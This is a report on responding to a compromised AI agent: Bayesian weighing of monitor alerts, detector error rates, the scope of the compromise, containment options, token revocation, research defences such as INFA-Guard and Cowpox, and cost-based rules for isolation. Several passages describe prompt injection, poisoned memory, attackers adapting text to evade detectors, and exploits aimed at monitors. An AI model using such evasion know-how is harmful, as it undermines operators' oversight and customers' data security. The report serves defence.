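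The result depends heavily on what share of sessions is compromised to begin with. If it is one in 1,000, the alert raises the chance that this session is compromised to 2%, and both signs together raise it to 26%. If it is one in ten, the alert alone raises the chance to 67%.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence about what starting figure is realistic. They collected over a million web pages that a deployed browser agent had read and a classifier or keyword rules had flagged as suspicious. Three models judged that 5.3% of these pages contained a real injection. In a test on seven agents, the unmodified injections succeeded on only 0.5–4% of tasks. Even at the top of that range, about two in every 1,000 suspicious pages would have compromised the agent. But when they let an attacking program revise each injection up to 64 times using feedback from the agent, success rose to 31–95%.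 The 1% starting figure may therefore be too high for a company that meets only stray attacks, and much too low for one that an attacker has targeted.

### When two signs share a cause

The jump from 15% to 78% depends on the signs being independent, which they often aren't. If a manager asks the support agent to send a large file to a new auditor, that one harmless request can produce both the alert and the unfamiliar address.

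Suppose the second sign still appears in 40% of compromised sessions and 2% of healthy ones overall, but in 20% of the healthy sessions that have already set off the alert. Among sessions with an alert, the ratio is then 40 ÷ 20 = 2 instead of 20. Both signs appear in 36 compromised sessions and 99 healthy ones, so a session with both has a 27% chance of being compromised. In the extreme case, all 198 healthy sessions with the second sign also set off the alert, and the chance stays at 15%, the same as with the alert alone.

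An operator who multiplied the ratios as if the signs were independent would get 78% in all three cases. To avoid this mistake, the company should check how often the second sign appears in past false alerts, rather than in all healthy sessions. It should also prefer a second sign from a different source, because two detectors that read the same message are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, the database's record of a login from an unknown machine doesn't depend on how either detector interprets text.

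### How accurate the detectors are

The monitor in the example performs about as well as the better ones researchers have measured. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to the measured rates, assuming that 1% of sessions are compromised. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for rogue agents, while Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDojo and a set of synthetic sessions called AgentDrift. AlignmentCheck is a released monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

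| Monitor and test | Compromised sessions flagged | Healthy sessions flagged | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, *StepShield* | 95% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Fixed rules, *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 19% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 3% |
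| Classifier trained on AgentDrift, AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 4% |

*StepShield* reports that about 60% of its judge's alerts were correct, given that 8.1% of its test cases were rogue. Test sets often contain a much higher share of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the samples. A monitor could therefore look precise in a published test and still overwhelm a company with false alerts if attacks there are rarer.

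The two AgentDojo rows show that the same monitor can perform much better with a different model. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5, its false-alarm rate was eight times higher on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo. This may be partly because more than a quarter of AgentDrift's harmless test sessions were deliberately made hard to tell from attacks. The trained classifier flagged 39% of those sessions, compared with 12% of the ordinary harmless ones.

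Trained classifiers also performed poorly when conditions changed. When the researchers hid all the tool names to simulate new tools, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. No classifier trained on AgentDrift did better than chance at ranking AgentDojo sessions. The company should therefore measure its monitor's error rates again if it gives the support agent several new tools.

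Other detectors scan incoming text for injections and ignore what the agent does. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen of them on tool outputs, including some from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password update as an attack with complete confidence. It wrongly flagged about 30% of clean AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because a task involves several outputs. To interpret a false-alarm rate, an operator needs to know whether it is per message or per session.

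Liu then set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best, Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of injections on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95% on BIPIA, an older benchmark that supplied some of its training data, but only 2% on AgentDojo. If 1% of outputs contained injections, only 45% of even Horizon-Labs's alerts on AgentDojo would be correct. A correct alert would show that an injection was attempted, not that it compromised the agent.

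False-alarm rates changed much less between the two agent benchmarks than detection rates did. They are also easy to measure, since the company only needs to run the detector on tool outputs it knows to be clean. It has no similarly easy way to learn how many future attacks the detector will catch.

Larger models still raise false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14–15% of benign web pages, while a small detector trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.4–7.4%. The team trained and tested that detector on pages from the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages.

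### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can change their text until it gets past a detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave an automated attacker each detector's verdict and confidence score. The attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks, as one would expect if the detectors share weaknesses.

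Weaker attackers can also evade detectors. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a simple automatic rewriter turned about one injection in six into a version that still worked and that the detector classified as safe with near-certainty. In a small preliminary test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none after the attackers adapted them.

*PIShield* (2025) reports a contrary result. Its detector uses signals from inside a language model, and it missed few attacks, even those adapted to it. The paper suggests that it may be hard to write an attack that is both stealthy and effective. That is possible, but the evidence comes from the defence's own designers. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were also originally reported to have near-zero attack success, and that team did not test PIShield.

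A determined attacker weakens the evidence from a detector's silence more than the evidence from an alert. Suppose the attacker evades the company's detector so often that it catches only 10% of compromised sessions, while still flagging 5% of healthy ones. Silence then lowers the chance of compromise from 1% to 0.95%, instead of to 0.1%, and an alert raises it only to 2%. Real attackers may not see the detector's score, as Nasr's did, and their failed attempts may leave traces. Still, a company that suspects a targeted attack shouldn't clear the support agent just because its detector found nothing.

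### Session, memory or credential

The operator also has to work out how far the compromise reaches. If it affects only the current session, ending that session and blocking the hostile text may be enough, but poisoned memory or a stolen token calls for broader isolation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has separate playbooks for prompt injection, memory injection and one form of credential abuse.

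| What the compromise affects | Evidence for it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the session | The behaviour begins after the agent reads one hostile item, and a fresh session without it behaves normally | Notes that the session wrote, or a token that it leaked, before it ended |
| Stored memory | Fresh sessions repeat the behaviour with the old notes and stop without them | A note that acts only on a trigger, such as one customer's name |
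| The credential | The database recorded requests that none of the company's programs made | A thief who has the token but hasn't used it yet |

To check whether the credential was stolen, the company compares the database's log with the logs of the programs that are supposed to use the shared account. Suppose the database recorded 412 requests from the account on Tuesday, but the logs from the two agents' harnesses and the reporting job show only 409. The company has to explain the other three. If they came from an unfamiliar machine, a thief probably has the token. The company should also search the agent's outputs for the token. If the agent printed it or sent it anywhere, it is safest to assume that someone has a copy, even if every request is accounted for.

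The company can check the memory by running copies of the agent in a test environment with fake tools, some with the old notes and some without. One run of each isn't enough, because language models can respond differently to the same input. Participants at NIST's May workshop said this makes AI incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a poisoned note takes effect in one run out of five, ten runs will all look normal about 11% of the time. Somebody should therefore also read the notes, starting with those the agent wrote after the hostile item arrived.

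The company can conclude that only the session is compromised once it has ruled out the other two possibilities. If it isolates only the session before finishing those checks, it risks missing a wider compromise.

### Similar agents and second opinions

The agencies advise operators to check whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failure, according to the National Law Review. This matters because, once the support agent is known to be compromised, any agent that shares its model, plug-ins, documents or memory has a prior probability of compromise well above 1%. If the billing agent's prior is 10%, Bayes' rule gives a 67% probability of compromise after the same alert that gave 15% for the support agent. If another agent uses the same plug-in but different notes and behaves normally, the support agent's notes become a likelier cause than the plug-in.

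Simultaneous alerts on similar agents may share a harmless cause. For example, a software update that changes the format of tool outputs could set off the monitor on every agent in the same hour.

The agencies also tell operators to verify key facts with humans and to cross-check them with models from a different family. The human check can be as simple as phoning the manager to ask whether the export was theirs, using a number from the staff directory rather than one the agent supplied. The answer doesn't depend on any log or model, so it is probably the most independent second sign the company can get.

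A model from another family is less likely to share the suspect agent's flaws, particularly if the fault lies in a model that both agents and monitors use. But it may read the same hostile text and be manipulated by it too. The agencies warn that an agent's outputs may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. A model that reviews the logs therefore shouldn't hold the company's credentials, and a person should check its main findings against the database's own records.

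## Ways to cut an agent off, and what each leaves working

Once the company has some idea whether the compromise lies in one session, the stored notes or a credential, it needs to know what it can switch off. The table lists nine measures for the support agent, from narrowest to broadest. The times are rough because they depend on how the company built its systems.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | How soon it works | Who loses service |
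|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | The agent's current run | Saved notes, leaked tokens, the next session | Seconds | The customer in that session |
| Switch to read-only mode | New changes and messages from the agent | Stolen tokens, leaks through lookups | Seconds to minutes | Customers who need a reply or a change |
| Block one tool at the gateway | The agent's calls to that tool | Other tools that do the same thing, calls that bypass the gateway | From the next call | Customers whose requests need that tool |
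| Freeze shared memory | New false notes | Old false notes, unless reading stops too | Seconds to minutes | The billing agent, if it can't read the notes |
| Close outbound network access | Data leaving for unapproved destinations | Approved destinations, damage inside the company | Seconds for new connections | Any tool that calls an outside service |
| Revoke the agent's own tokens | Use of those tokens by the agent or a thief | Tokens that stay valid until they expire, other credentials | At once, or up to an hour or more | Customers of the support agent |
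| Revoke the shared account | Use of the account by anyone | The same | The same | Both agents, then the nightly report |
| Pause similar agents | The same fault in other agents | Stolen tokens, data already altered | Seconds to minutes | Everyone who relies on those agents |
| Shut everything down | All further work by the company's programs | Data already copied, stolen keys to outside services | Minutes or longer | Everyone |

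The support agent has no tokens of its own to revoke yet, because it uses the shared account. Broader measures don't always include the narrower ones. Stopping every agent, for example, leaves a stolen token working.

### Stopping a session or some of its tools

Stopping the harness ends the session, but the database will still finish any request it has already accepted, and sub-agents or scheduled jobs that the session started may keep running. The operator needs a stop control that the agent can't interfere with. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves.

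Operators can enforce read-only mode in several places. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest option, because hostile text may override it. Removing the write tools from the harness is safer. Refusing write calls at the gateway is safer still, because the gateway can block them even if someone has tampered with the harness. The company could also make the database account read-only, but then the billing agent couldn't record refunds.

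Lookups can leak data too. An agent that can open web pages can put a customer's details into the address it requests, and the site's owner can then read them in the server's log. Read-only mode therefore has to limit where the agent can send requests.

Blocking one tool makes sense when the agent is misusing that tool and the rest of its work is useful. The company could block exports and let the support agent keep answering questions. But an agent that can run its own database queries may be able to produce the same export without the export tool. Similarly, blocking shell commands stopped the OpenClaw worm's harmful tasks but not its spread. It would be safer to block all bulk reads, whichever tool requests them.

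A gateway also can't block calls that go around it. If the database accepts connections from any machine, a thief with the token can connect directly. Restricting the database to connections from the gateway means the thief has to get through the gateway first.

### Freezing memory and closing the network

The company can make the shared memory read-only for every agent. This prevents new false notes, but the billing agent will still read the old ones. To stop that, the company has to hide the notes it has marked as suspect, or all of them if it can't tell which are safe. A person would then probably have to check the refunds.

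The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the US agencies' October guidance recommends restricting an agent's network access to a strict allowlist of approved destinations and routing its traffic through a monitored gateway. An operator that already has an allowlist can shorten it in seconds. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the operator should also close existing connections.

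An allowlist can't separate legitimate traffic from malicious traffic to the same destination. The support agent replies to customers through an approved mail server, so an attacker posing as a customer could receive stolen records by email. Closing all outbound access would prevent this, but if another company hosts the agent's model, it would also cut the harness off from the model and stop the agent altogether.

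### How revocation works

Many services issue tokens under OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. An authorization server issues a program an access token and a refresh token. The program shows the access token to a service, such as a database, to use it. When the access token expires, the program exchanges the refresh token for a new access token.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, and less where the risk is higher. Refresh tokens may last longer. The report, NIST IR 8587, is a draft for federal agencies and cloud providers, but ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies' October guidance on agents refers to it.

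How quickly revocation works depends mostly on how the service checks the access token. Some tokens are only references, and the service checks with the authorization server each time one is used, so the server can reject a revoked token on its next use. Self-contained tokens carry their own permissions and expiry time under a digital signature, and the service checks these without contacting the authorization server. Such a token can work until it expires, even if the operator has disabled the account or removed its role (API Evangelist, 2026). Self-contained tokens are popular because they suit large systems that handle many requests.

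Suppose the support agent receives a self-contained, one-hour access token at 10:00, and the company revokes its refresh token at 10:20. Anyone who holds the access token can still use it until 11:00. A thief exporting 50 customer records a minute could take another 2,000 in that time. With five-minute tokens, the thief could take at most 250. But a program running all day would need 288 new tokens instead of 24, and it would fail much sooner if the authorization server went down.

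Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that self-contained access tokens can't always be revoked everywhere immediately. One person or program may have many in use at different services, and cutting them all off can be extremely complicated or technically impossible. They require the authorization server to end sessions when it suspects a compromise and to refuse the associated refresh tokens until the user has logged in again.

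The company can block a token before it expires if it can give the service newer information than the token contains. For example, the gateway could reject the token by its unique identifier. A more drastic option is to withdraw the key that the authorization server uses to sign tokens. Once the withdrawal reaches the services, they will reject every token signed with that key, including those of healthy programs.

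### Ways revocation can fail

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If the team revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and whoever holds it can get a new access token. The team should therefore revoke the refresh token.

The server sends the same success code whether it has revoked the token or doesn't recognise it, so a team that submits the wrong token can't tell from the reply. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the team has to assume the token still works and try again.

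Lodderstedt and colleagues note that even a successful revocation can take time to reach every server, so some may still accept the token after others reject it. Changes to cloud permissions can also lag because the provider has to copy them to many machines. The company can check by trying a harmless lookup with the old token at each service and location that used to accept it, since a refusal at one doesn't prove that the others will refuse too.

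The standard also limits who can make the request. A program can revoke only tokens issued to it, and it has to identify itself first, so a security team may lack the credentials to make a request on the agent's behalf. These rules work when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, which is what the standard was mainly for. Lodderstedt and colleagues say the standard generally isn't meant to counter token theft.

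*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting a security tool revoke all of a user's tokens with one request to the authorization server. The user would then have to log in again to get new ones. This would be much quicker than finding each token, but if several programs share an account, it would cut them all off at once. Self-contained tokens would also keep working until they expired, unless the services accepting them checked for revocations.

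### Credentials that someone has already copied

The company also has to revoke every other credential the agent could have used. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the October guidance advises this. Credentials for outside services need particular care because a copy held elsewhere can still work after the company stops the agent or closes its own network.

OpenCode, a software company, told some users of its hosted service in October 2026 that their keys to model providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and in one case $1,700 in a single night, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. The company said 1.4% of users were affected. Only the provider that issued a key can revoke it, at the request of the account holder, who may not know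 about the leak. Operators should therefore keep a list of each agent's credentials, with the issuer and the person who can cancel each one.

Operators can make copied tokens less useful by tying them to a device. Each time a program presents the token, it has to prove that it holds a secret key stored on that device. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent's requests come from the right device. API Evangelist also notes that tying a token to a device doesn't remove permissions that should have ended, so a self-contained token can keep working after it is revoked, even if it is properly tied.

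### Why each agent needs its own identity

If the invented company gave each program its own identity, it could revoke the support agent's tokens without disrupting the billing agent or the report. It could also give the report read-only access, so that someone who stole its token couldn't change customer records.

This idea has a lot of support. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of submissions to NIST, lists agent identities with limited credentials among the most repeated requests. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder recommends giving each agent a separate, short-lived and revocable credential. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's May workshop called for more work on containment based on an agent's permissions, because an agent may reach so many services that isolating one machine isn't enough.

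The company can make even narrower cuts if it issues a separate token for each service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require every token to name the service it is for, and every service to reject tokens meant for another. The company could then revoke the support agent's access to customer records and still let it search the document index.

Separate identities don't stop agents from sharing data, however. The billing agent would still read the support agent's notes. Separate identities also take work to maintain, because each one needs an owner, a list of permissions and a way to revoke it.

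If the company has to act before making this change, it can create new identities for the billing agent and the nightly report, then revoke the shared account. This keeps the interruption short, but a thief can use the old token while staff set up the new ones. Revoking the shared account first cuts off the thief sooner, but it stops the billing agent until its new identity is ready. Either way, staff must keep the new tokens out of the shared memory and anywhere else the support agent can read.

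### Pausing similar agents and shutting down

Pausing similar agents helps when they may share the cause of the compromise. According to Clubic, the October guidance advises operators to suspend training or tests of similar agents if the incident is severe enough. If only a shared plug-in is suspect, the operator may be able to disable it everywhere and leave the agents running, although some of their tasks will fail.

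A full shutdown stops the company's own programs from doing further harm, whichever one is at fault. The October guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Monitor problems are easy to overlook as a reason for shutdown because an operator may see no sign of harm when its monitor fails.

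Shutdown can't recall a sent email or a copied record. When somebody restarts the machines, scheduled jobs may run again and agents may resume half-finished tasks, so the company needs to disable those jobs and clear the task queues before it switches anything back on.

### Containment by type of system

The Coalition for Secure AI groups containment measures by how a system is built. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs.)

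| Type of system | The Coalition's containment measures |
|---|---|
| Model alone | Validate inputs, filter content, lower the temperature |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge the conversation history |
| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data source, check what the model retrieves |
| Agent with tools | Disable tools, strengthen authorization, check for least privilege |
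| Agent that also retrieves documents | Combine these measures, with attention to the interfaces between parts |

For any of these systems, the Coalition also suggests adding emergency prompt filters, limiting the rate of requests, isolating a component, and blocking particular users or network addresses. The support agent has tools, memory and documents, so the company would need to combine measures from several rows.

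Lowering the temperature makes a model's behaviour more predictable, but that might only mean it follows a hostile instruction more consistently. Freezing a shared memory is usually a better first step than resetting it, because a reset would remove the notes that the billing agent needs along with the false ones, and possibly the best evidence of the attack.

### When poor visibility leads to a wider shutdown

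Japan's AI Safety Institute worries that organisations will suspend whole systems because they can't see which part has gone wrong. It therefore judges a response by the ability to observe what an AI system is doing and the ability to control it.

An organisation that can both observe and control a system can cut out the faulty part and leave the rest running. If it can control the system but not observe it, it tends to cut off too much. With observation alone, it can see the harm but can't stop it. The Institute calls a system that its operator can neither observe nor control "unmanaged", and considers this the most dangerous case.

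The invented company can control the shared account but can't see which of the three programs made the odd exports, so it may have to stop them all. If it instead found that a thief had a self-contained token, it would know what to block but might have no way to block it before it expired.

The Institute wants operators to isolate the smallest part they can, such as one outside service or one version of a model. In one of its examples, a document store contains personal information by mistake, and an operator that can't find and isolate the file may have to shut down the whole system. In another, a planning agent reads a hidden instruction in a report and orders a shipment. Good controls let the company block that order while everything else continues. Without them, the goods leave before anyone notices, and neither of the company's suppliers can explain why.

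These examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often organisations suspend too much. But the mechanism is plausible, and the company's shared account is a good example of it. It also means better logs can make containment less disruptive as well as help with detection.

### Correcting infected agents without removing them

Two research systems try to contain an infection while keeping the affected agents working. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes attacking agents, which an attacker controls directly, from infected agents, which were healthy until another agent misled them. In one test, defending against the attacking agents alone was not enough. After three rounds of discussion, the share of agents misbehaving was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than with a defence against both kinds of agent.

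INFA-Guard uses a neural network that reads the agents' messages from round to round and estimates the chance that each agent is an attacker and the chance that it is infected. It also uses information about which agents talk to each other, because an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour. If an agent is flagged as infected but all its neighbours look healthy, the system has either raised a false alarm or missed a compromised neighbour.

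The system replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. The copy has the same model, role, memory and tools as that agent. The system leaves infected agents in place but uses a language model to remove the malicious content from their replies. The infected agents should then recover as they read more healthy messages.

The table shows the results after three rounds with GPT-4o-mini. A group succeeded if the majority gave the right answer or, in the tool attacks, resisted the attack.

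| Attack | Agents misbehaving without defence | Agents misbehaving with INFA-Guard | Groups succeeding without defence | Groups succeeding with INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| Injection, general knowledge | 41.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Injection, mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 2.1% | 33.3% | 98.3% |
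| Memory attack | 38.3% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 96.7% |

INFA-Guard cut the share of misbehaving agents by an average of 33 percentage points across tests that included the same tasks run with a larger Qwen model. Its advantage over other defences was much smaller. G-Safeguard, an earlier system, matched it on the mathematics questions with both models. In groups of 50 agents, INFA-Guard reduced misbehaviour from 17.3% to 9.2% without retraining. In one comparison, it increased input tokens by 7.2% and output tokens by 9.3% (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes).

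The tests suit INFA-Guard's method of replacing agents, because the agents were all discussing the same question and one could easily stand in for another. In the invented company, a copy of the billing agent couldn't do the support agent's job. INFA-Guard also needs at least one round of messages before it can act, and by then an agent with real tools might have sent the records. The success rates come from groups under attack, so they don't show how much a false alarm would disrupt a healthy group.

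*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests an unusual approach, spreading a cure the same way the infection spreads. The paper simulates 128 agents that can interpret images and talk in random pairs. Each agent keeps an album of ten images and retrieves one to discuss. A hostile image can spread because the attacker has altered it to rank highly in retrieval, and because it makes the agent behave maliciously and pass it on.

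In the main tests, the defender controlled only four of the agents. When one of them received a suspicious image, it made a harmless one that ranked slightly higher whenever the recent conversation contained malicious content. Infected agents then retrieved the harmless image instead of the hostile one and passed it to others. The team proved, in a simplified model, that the infection dies out if the harmless image cures infected agents faster than the hostile image reinfects cured ones.

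With Cowpox, 0–3% of agents were infected after 50 rounds, compared with 94–99% without it. But at round 32, 51–64% were still infected, and 84–92% had been infected at some point. When the defender controlled 16 agents, the peak infection rate fell to roughly 40%. Cowpox is therefore better at ending an outbreak than at preventing one, and would be little use against an attack that does its damage in the first few minutes.

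The team also had GPT-4o score the agents' answers to ordinary requests. Cowpox barely changed the scores of a healthy group. In an infected group, the scores fell sharply and eventually recovered. However, the agents tended to choose the same one or two cure images, which made their conversations repetitive, and the cure couldn't fully restore information the attack had destroyed. The team tested only one kind of simulated system. An operator might also hesitate to fill its agents' memories with another self-spreading item during an incident, particularly since agents that forgot the cure could be infected again.

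### Cutting access without losing the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI advises teams to make forensic copies before containment. These include the document index and, where the team has them, the model's weights. The Coalition also wants teams to keep the prompts, settings and raw outputs. But if the support agent is sending out customer records, the company can't let it continue while somebody copies files. A sensible order starts with cuts that are quick and easy to reverse:

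1. Note the time, and start a log of everything the response team does.
2. Block exports and outbound traffic, freeze the shared memory, and pause the agent's process without ending it.
3. Copy the paused process, the conversation, the notes, the document index and the configuration to storage that no agent can reach. Save the logs from the database and the gateway.
4. Revoke the tokens.
5. End the session, and leave any deletion for the clean-up.

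If a thief is using the token, revocation should move up to the second step, because pausing the agent won't stop the thief. The team must then have another way to read the logs, since revoking the shared account would lock out investigators who rely on it.

Ending the session should come late because it may erase temporary files and the text the model was working from. If another company hosts the model, the operator can't copy the weights, but it can record the exact version and ask the host to keep its own records. Any saved copies may contain hostile text and working credentials, so few people should have access to them, and nobody should load them into another agent with live tools.

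### Keeping the work going

Handing the agent's work to staff is the simplest fallback, but there may not be enough of them. If the support agent handles 10,000 sessions a week and a person needs six minutes for each, the work takes 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. The company could send only refunds and urgent cases to staff and tell other customers to expect a delay. Staff need their own accounts and should know that the agent's notes may be false.

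A clean substitute agent can handle more work, provided it doesn't share the cause of the compromise. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests switching to another version or model, which may help if someone has tampered with the original model, but not if the problem is a poisoned note that the new model can also read. The substitute should have its own identity, no access to the suspect notes, and at first no power to export records or approve refunds.

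The company also shouldn't give the substitute the old agent's unfinished tasks as they stand, because of the risk that the Tencent experiments found in inherited work. The substitute can start again from each customer's original message, after somebody has checked the messages that arrived around the time of the odd exports.

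## Weighing the harm of staying connected against the cost of isolation

Each cut in the previous section prevents some harm but also stops some useful work. To compare the cuts, the company can estimate two amounts for each one. The lost function is the value of the legitimate work that stops. The residual harm is the harm that a compromise can still do once the measure is in place. The company should choose the measure with the lowest expected cost:

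expected cost = lost function + (probability of compromise × residual harm)

Lost function affects the company whether or not the agent is compromised. Residual harm occurs only if the agent is compromised, so only that harm should be weighted by the probability of compromise.

### The rule applied to the support agent

The dollar-per-hour figures in the table are invented. The probabilities come from the earlier example, where the probability was 15% after one alert and 78% after an alert with an independent second sign. The table also assumes that whatever affected the suspicious session could affect the whole agent.

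| Measure | Lost function | Residual harm if compromised | Expected cost at 15% | Expected cost at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 31,200 |
| Read-only mode | 800 | 10,000 | **2,300** | 8,600 |
| Disconnect the agent | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,600 | **5,120** |
| Revoke the shared account | 12,000 | 500 | 12,075 | 12,390 |

At a 15% probability, read-only mode is the best option because it gives up little work and removes three-quarters of the potential harm. At 78%, disconnecting the agent is better because read-only lookups could still leak customer records. Revoking the shared account would sacrifice too much work at either probability.

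A stricter measure becomes the better choice once the probability passes a switching point, where the two expected costs are equal:

switching point = extra lost function ÷ reduction in residual harm

Moving from no action to read-only mode is worthwhile if the probability of compromise is above 800 ÷ 30,000, or 2.7%. For moving from read-only mode to disconnection, the threshold is 1,200 ÷ 6,000, or 20%. For moving from disconnection to revoking the account, it is 10,000 ÷ 3,500, or 286%. No probability can be that high, so with these figures the company shouldn't revoke the account even if it is certain of the compromise. The same table can help the company decide when to restore access as the probability falls.

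Both real switching points are well below 50%, so the company should sometimes restrict an agent that is probably healthy, because a restriction does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

A mild option, such as a read-only mode, also helps. Without one, the company would take no action until the probability reached 5.6% (2,000 ÷ 36,000), and then it would disconnect the agent. At 4%, it would leave the agent with full access, even though a small restriction would have been worth its cost.

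### How much the estimates matter

Companies will rarely know these amounts precisely, but a mistake near a switching point costs little. At 15%, disconnecting the agent instead of putting it in read-only mode costs an extra $300 an hour, while doing nothing costs an extra $3,700.

Suppose the company has underestimated every residual harm by half. The true switching points are then 1.3% and 10%, so at 15% it should disconnect the agent. Compared with disconnecting, it loses $600 an hour if it chooses read-only mode and $8,800 an hour if it does nothing. The company can therefore use rough figures to decide whether to act, even if it can't reliably use them to choose between two neighbouring measures.

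More seriously, the company may leave out harm to customers because it doesn't pay for that harm directly. The rule also treats a guaranteed loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should isolate the agent at lower probabilities than the table suggests.

The hourly amounts can also change during an incident. The company loses less by revoking the shared account once the billing agent has its own identity, and a thief who has already copied every customer record can't do the same harm again. But harm may grow if the compromise is spreading between agents. The company should update the table when it learns something important, and at least every few hours.

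### If someone has copied the token

Now suppose an attacker who compromised the support agent would also have copied the shared account's token. Restricting the agent then does little to limit the harm, so the residual harm rises to $32,000 an hour in read-only mode and $30,000 an hour after disconnection. The other figures stay the same.

| Measure | Residual harm if compromised | Expected cost at 15% | Expected cost at 78% |
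|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 40,000 | 6,000 | 31,200 |
| Read-only mode | 32,000 | **5,600** | 25,760 |
| Disconnect the agent | 30,000 | 6,500 | 25,400 |
| Revoke the shared account | 500 | 12,075 | **12,390** |

At 78%, the company should now revoke the shared account, although this stops two healthy programs. Overall loss is lowest with read-only mode between 10% and about 36%, and with revocation above that. Disconnection never gives the lowest loss, because it stops more work than read-only mode and barely reduces the harm.

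The company may not know whether the token was stolen. At 78%, revoking the account when the token is safe costs about $7,300 an hour more than disconnecting only the agent. Disconnecting only the agent when the token was stolen costs about $13,000 an hour more than revoking the account. The company should therefore revoke the account if the chance that a compromise includes a stolen token is more than 7,270 ÷ (7,270 + 13,010), or a little over a third. Comparing the database's log with the programs' own logs is a good use of the first few minutes because the result can change the decision.

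If the support agent had its own token instead of sharing an account, revoking it might cost the same $2,000 in lost function as disconnection and leave $500 in residual harm. The expected cost at 78% would be $2,390 instead of $12,390. The company pays the extra $10,000 an hour because other programs use the same login.

### Choosing when to act

The table compares measures at one moment, but evidence keeps arriving and the company can always act later. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing when to act, given that waiting may bring better information or opportunities but also has drawbacks. For example, someone selling a house may get a higher offer by waiting, but has to keep paying for the house until it sells.

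The company's problem is harder because it can't see whether the agent is compromised. Researchers model such cases as partially observed Markov decision processes. The system has a hidden state, such as healthy or compromised, and the operator sees only signs of it, such as alerts. The operator keeps a belief, the current probability of each state, and uses it to choose an action. The action has a cost and may change the state. The operator then updates the belief as new signs arrive.

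Suppose the company believes there is a 15% chance that the agent is compromised, and a healthy agent has a 1% chance of becoming compromised in the next hour. The company first raises its estimate to 15.85% to account for this. If the monitor then raises no alert for an hour, applying Bayes' rule with the error rates from the earlier example lowers the estimate to about 2%. After another hour without an alert, it is about 0.3%. It never reaches zero, because a new compromise is always possible.

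*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) applies this approach to an organisation's network. The defender has a fixed number of actions in a set order, and at each step either takes the next one or waits. One action might revoke users' certificates, which recovers accounts that an attacker has taken over. The last action blocks all outside access, which ends both the intrusion and the service.

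Hammar and Stadler proved that an optimal policy for this problem has several thresholds, so the defender acts when its belief that there has been a compromise is high enough. The two switching points in the company's table have a similar form, but they don't account for what the company might learn by waiting.

### A system that decides when to recover its servers

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) presents TOLERANCE, a system that makes such decisions automatically. It runs copies of the same service on several servers, or nodes, so that the service can continue while some of them are compromised.

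Each node is healthy, compromised or crashed. A controller on each node counts security alerts, weighting serious ones more heavily, and updates its estimate of the probability that the node is compromised. It then either waits or recovers the node by replacing its software with a fresh copy. The controller and the alert system run in a protected part of the machine that, by assumption, an attacker can't reach.

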